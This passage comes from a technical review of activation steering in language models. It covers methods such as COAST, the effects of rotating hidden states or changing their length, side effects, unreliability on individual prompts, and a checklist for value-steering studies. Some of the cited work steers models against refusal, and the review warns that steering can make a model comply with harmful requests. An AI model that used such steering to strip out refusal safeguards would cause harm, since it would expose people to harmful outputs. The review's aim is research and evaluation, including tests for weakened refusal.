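- The best state is about (0.77, −0.23, 0.6), with a damage of 0.33.

The two states are equally close to the target, but the second does less damage because its small negative component partly cancels the effect on features that combine the second and third components. Pan and colleagues' spillover correction works similarly, but it protects a short list of named values, while this method protects whatever ordinary text uses.

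The steering method COAST finds the best hidden state in small steps and slows the model by 0.9% to 4%. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on four models by steering against refusal and measuring accuracy on six sets of questions. At the same level of steering success, models steered with COAST were up to 20 points more accurate than models steered with plain addition.

COAST's advantage over straight rotation, which also preserves length but ignores the matrix Σ, was much smaller than its advantage over plain addition. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.33 points, and rotation was slightly ahead in two of the four models. Steering success differed by at most about two points. Σ therefore contributed little in these tests, and nearly all the improvement over plain addition came from something that COAST shares with rotation.

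Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as measured damage rises, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 for Qwen2.5 14B on every set of questions. But they varied the damage by varying the steering strength, so almost any measure of how far the states moved would correlate with accuracy in that test.

The choice of text for Σ also matters for safety. Refusals of harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so COAST might give the directions involved in refusal little protection. The framework allows other weightings. For example, an operator could compute Σ from text in which the model refuses requests or gives careful advice.

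### Direction and length

Adding a vector to a hidden state changes both its length and its direction. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering them toward truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic text.

At a fixed steering strength α, adding the steering vector turns a short hidden state much further than a long one. For example, adding (2, 0) to (0, 1) gives a state with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the steering direction, but adding it to (0, 10) gives only 0.20.

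Hidden states encoded the concepts almost entirely in their direction. Probes worked about as well when the researchers scaled every state to the same length, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. This seems to support methods that rotate hidden states without changing their length, such as SphericalSteer.

But the hidden state's length affected the quality of the model's predictions. Suppose the steering direction is (1, 0), the hidden state is (3, 4), and the goal is to raise their cosine similarity from 0.6 to 0.8.

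| Edit | New state | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation at the original length | (4, 3) | 5 |
| Addition | (5.33, 4) | 6.67 |
| Rotation, then 20% longer | (4.8, 3.6) | 6 |

Aparin and Gaintseva found that, at high steering strengths, rotating a hidden state while keeping its original length damaged the models much more than adding a vector to reach the same direction. They measured the damage with MMLU and with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. At a target cosine of 0.7, making the rotated state 20% longer without changing its direction cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Results on the steered concepts changed by no more than about 2.5 points across the lengths tested.

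Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered state of fixed length has too little room for other information. In the example, rotation shrinks the second component from 4 to 3, while addition leaves it at 4. That can't be the whole explanation, because (4, 3) and (4.8, 3.6) contain the two components in the same proportions. Llama and Qwen models rescale each state before it enters a layer, so the next layer would receive nearly the same input from both versions. The longer state differs mainly in that whatever later layers add makes up a smaller share of it. Perhaps those layers respond badly to an unusual direction, and the extra length weakens the effect of their response.

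The fluency result is also limited. The perplexity test used Wikipedia passages, so it measured how steering affects the prediction of existing text, not how well the steered model writes. The researchers steered at only one layer. They also tried no length increase above 20%, so the best length could be greater.

Restoring the hidden states to their original length after a normal CAA push made little difference. Changes in length are therefore not harmful in themselves, and COAST might do better at high strengths if it let the states get slightly longer.

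### More strength, more side effects

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of famous people. As the steering strength increased, the target behaviour first became more pronounced and then faded, while the answers' coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. On a scale from 0 to 100, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and around 80 with prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. If these averages include the highest strengths, they exaggerate the loss at a well-chosen strength.

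The size of the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.045). More examples helped because they allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering suits inner dispositions better than roles that require knowledge. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. This conclusion would favour value steering, since a value is more like a disposition than a role that requires knowledge. But the paper's test of different steering strengths conflicts with the conclusion for some categories. In that test, stock characters such as pirates reached higher peak scores than personality traits did, although they scored only 67.1 in the comparison with prompting.

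Prompts also did better in a larger comparison. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following, bias, truthfulness and refusal. No method that edits hidden states expressed the target concept more strongly than a written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. Within each method, stronger effects on the target generally came with stronger side effects. In the 9-billion-parameter model, one of the more powerful methods raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the normalised side-effect measures by an average of 0.12.

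Side effects were also larger when the user wrote in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. Steering often still affected the target behaviour in these languages, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant, which a check on English prompts alone would miss.

The targets in that comparison came from a list of features found by sparse autoencoders, and many are much narrower than a value. The result also depends on how Yang and colleagues combined the measures into one score. Someone who cares only about refusal, for example, might rank the methods differently.

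### Inputs that resist steering

An average effect can hide inputs on which steering does nothing or backfires. According to Bas and Novak, Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that CAA failed to steer many behaviours at any layer or strength they tried. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Tan and colleagues also found that part of the apparent success on individual inputs came from irrelevant biases. Better prompts for computing the direction have not solved the problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested seven prompt wordings, and the effect varied greatly between inputs with all of them.

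In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) found that steering at standard strengths did not work on about a quarter of prompts. Their method adjusts the strength to each prompt, and they tested it on two-choice questions about subjects such as accepting correction and cooperating with other AI systems. A strength of 8 worked on almost every prompt, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

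The estimate of a quarter is probably optimistic, because it roughly matches the results for the best of ten directions on each set of questions, and that direction usually came from a different set. When Becker and colleagues steered with the direction computed from the same set, only about 57% of prompts moved the intended way on average. For cooperation with other AI systems, the direction computed from that set succeeded on 44.8% of prompts, while a direction for accepting correction succeeded on 76.6%, which suggests that a direction's name is a poor guide to its effects.

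Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tried to detect failures early. They generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge sorted the answers into three groups:

- too little steering, where the concept is missing
- success, where the answer expresses the concept and still addresses the prompt
- too much steering, where the answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently

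Only 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. These rates average over all steering strengths, including ones that were far too weak or too strong. The range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

Fan and colleagues predicted the outcome by generating only the first six tokens with steering, running the same tokens through the model without steering, and comparing the two sets of hidden states. For mean-difference directions, a classifier trained on these comparisons had a macro-F1 score (an average over the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.80 on concepts it had seen and about 0.72 on new ones. The first two tokens supplied more than 75% of the useful information, and the direction the states moved mattered more than the distance.

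The classifier correctly identified 87% to 93% of answers with too much steering, but it misclassified 20% to 37% of successful answers as having too little. It is therefore better at detecting a breakdown than at confirming that steering has worked. It also narrowed the search for a good steering strength. Trying only the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt found nearly as many successes as trying all of them, with about 11% as many tokens generated.

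An operator could use such a classifier to stop a bad answer after a few words and try again at another strength. But an answer counts as a success if it is coherent and expresses the concept, so a successful answer could still contain a factual error or comply with a request that the model would normally refuse.

### Checks for a value-steering study

A study of value steering should score the same steered answers for the value and for everything else it might have changed. With Ong's design, one direction requires 96 prompts with 20 answers each, or 1,920 answers, which is affordable for a study of a few values. The most useful checks are:

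- Score the other values, along with ordinary behaviours such as initiative and brevity. A rise in benevolence means little if the model has simply started to write more.
- Report the results at every strength, and choose the strength on cases that are not part of the final test. Fluency and relevance need separate scores, because a fluent answer can ignore the question.
- Give the share of inputs that moved toward the value, stayed where they were and moved away from it, as well as the average.
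- Include a well-written prompt as a baseline, and compare side effects at a strength where steering and the prompt express the value equally.
- Apply the random-direction and shuffled-label controls to the side effects as well as to the value.
- State how far steering turned the hidden states and how much it changed their length, as well as α.
- Test the languages that users will write in.

Checking whether steering weakens refusal requires a larger test than most studies would use. If steering makes a model comply with 1% of harmful requests, a test with 100 independent requests has a 37% chance of finding no failures. With 300 requests, that chance falls to about 5%.
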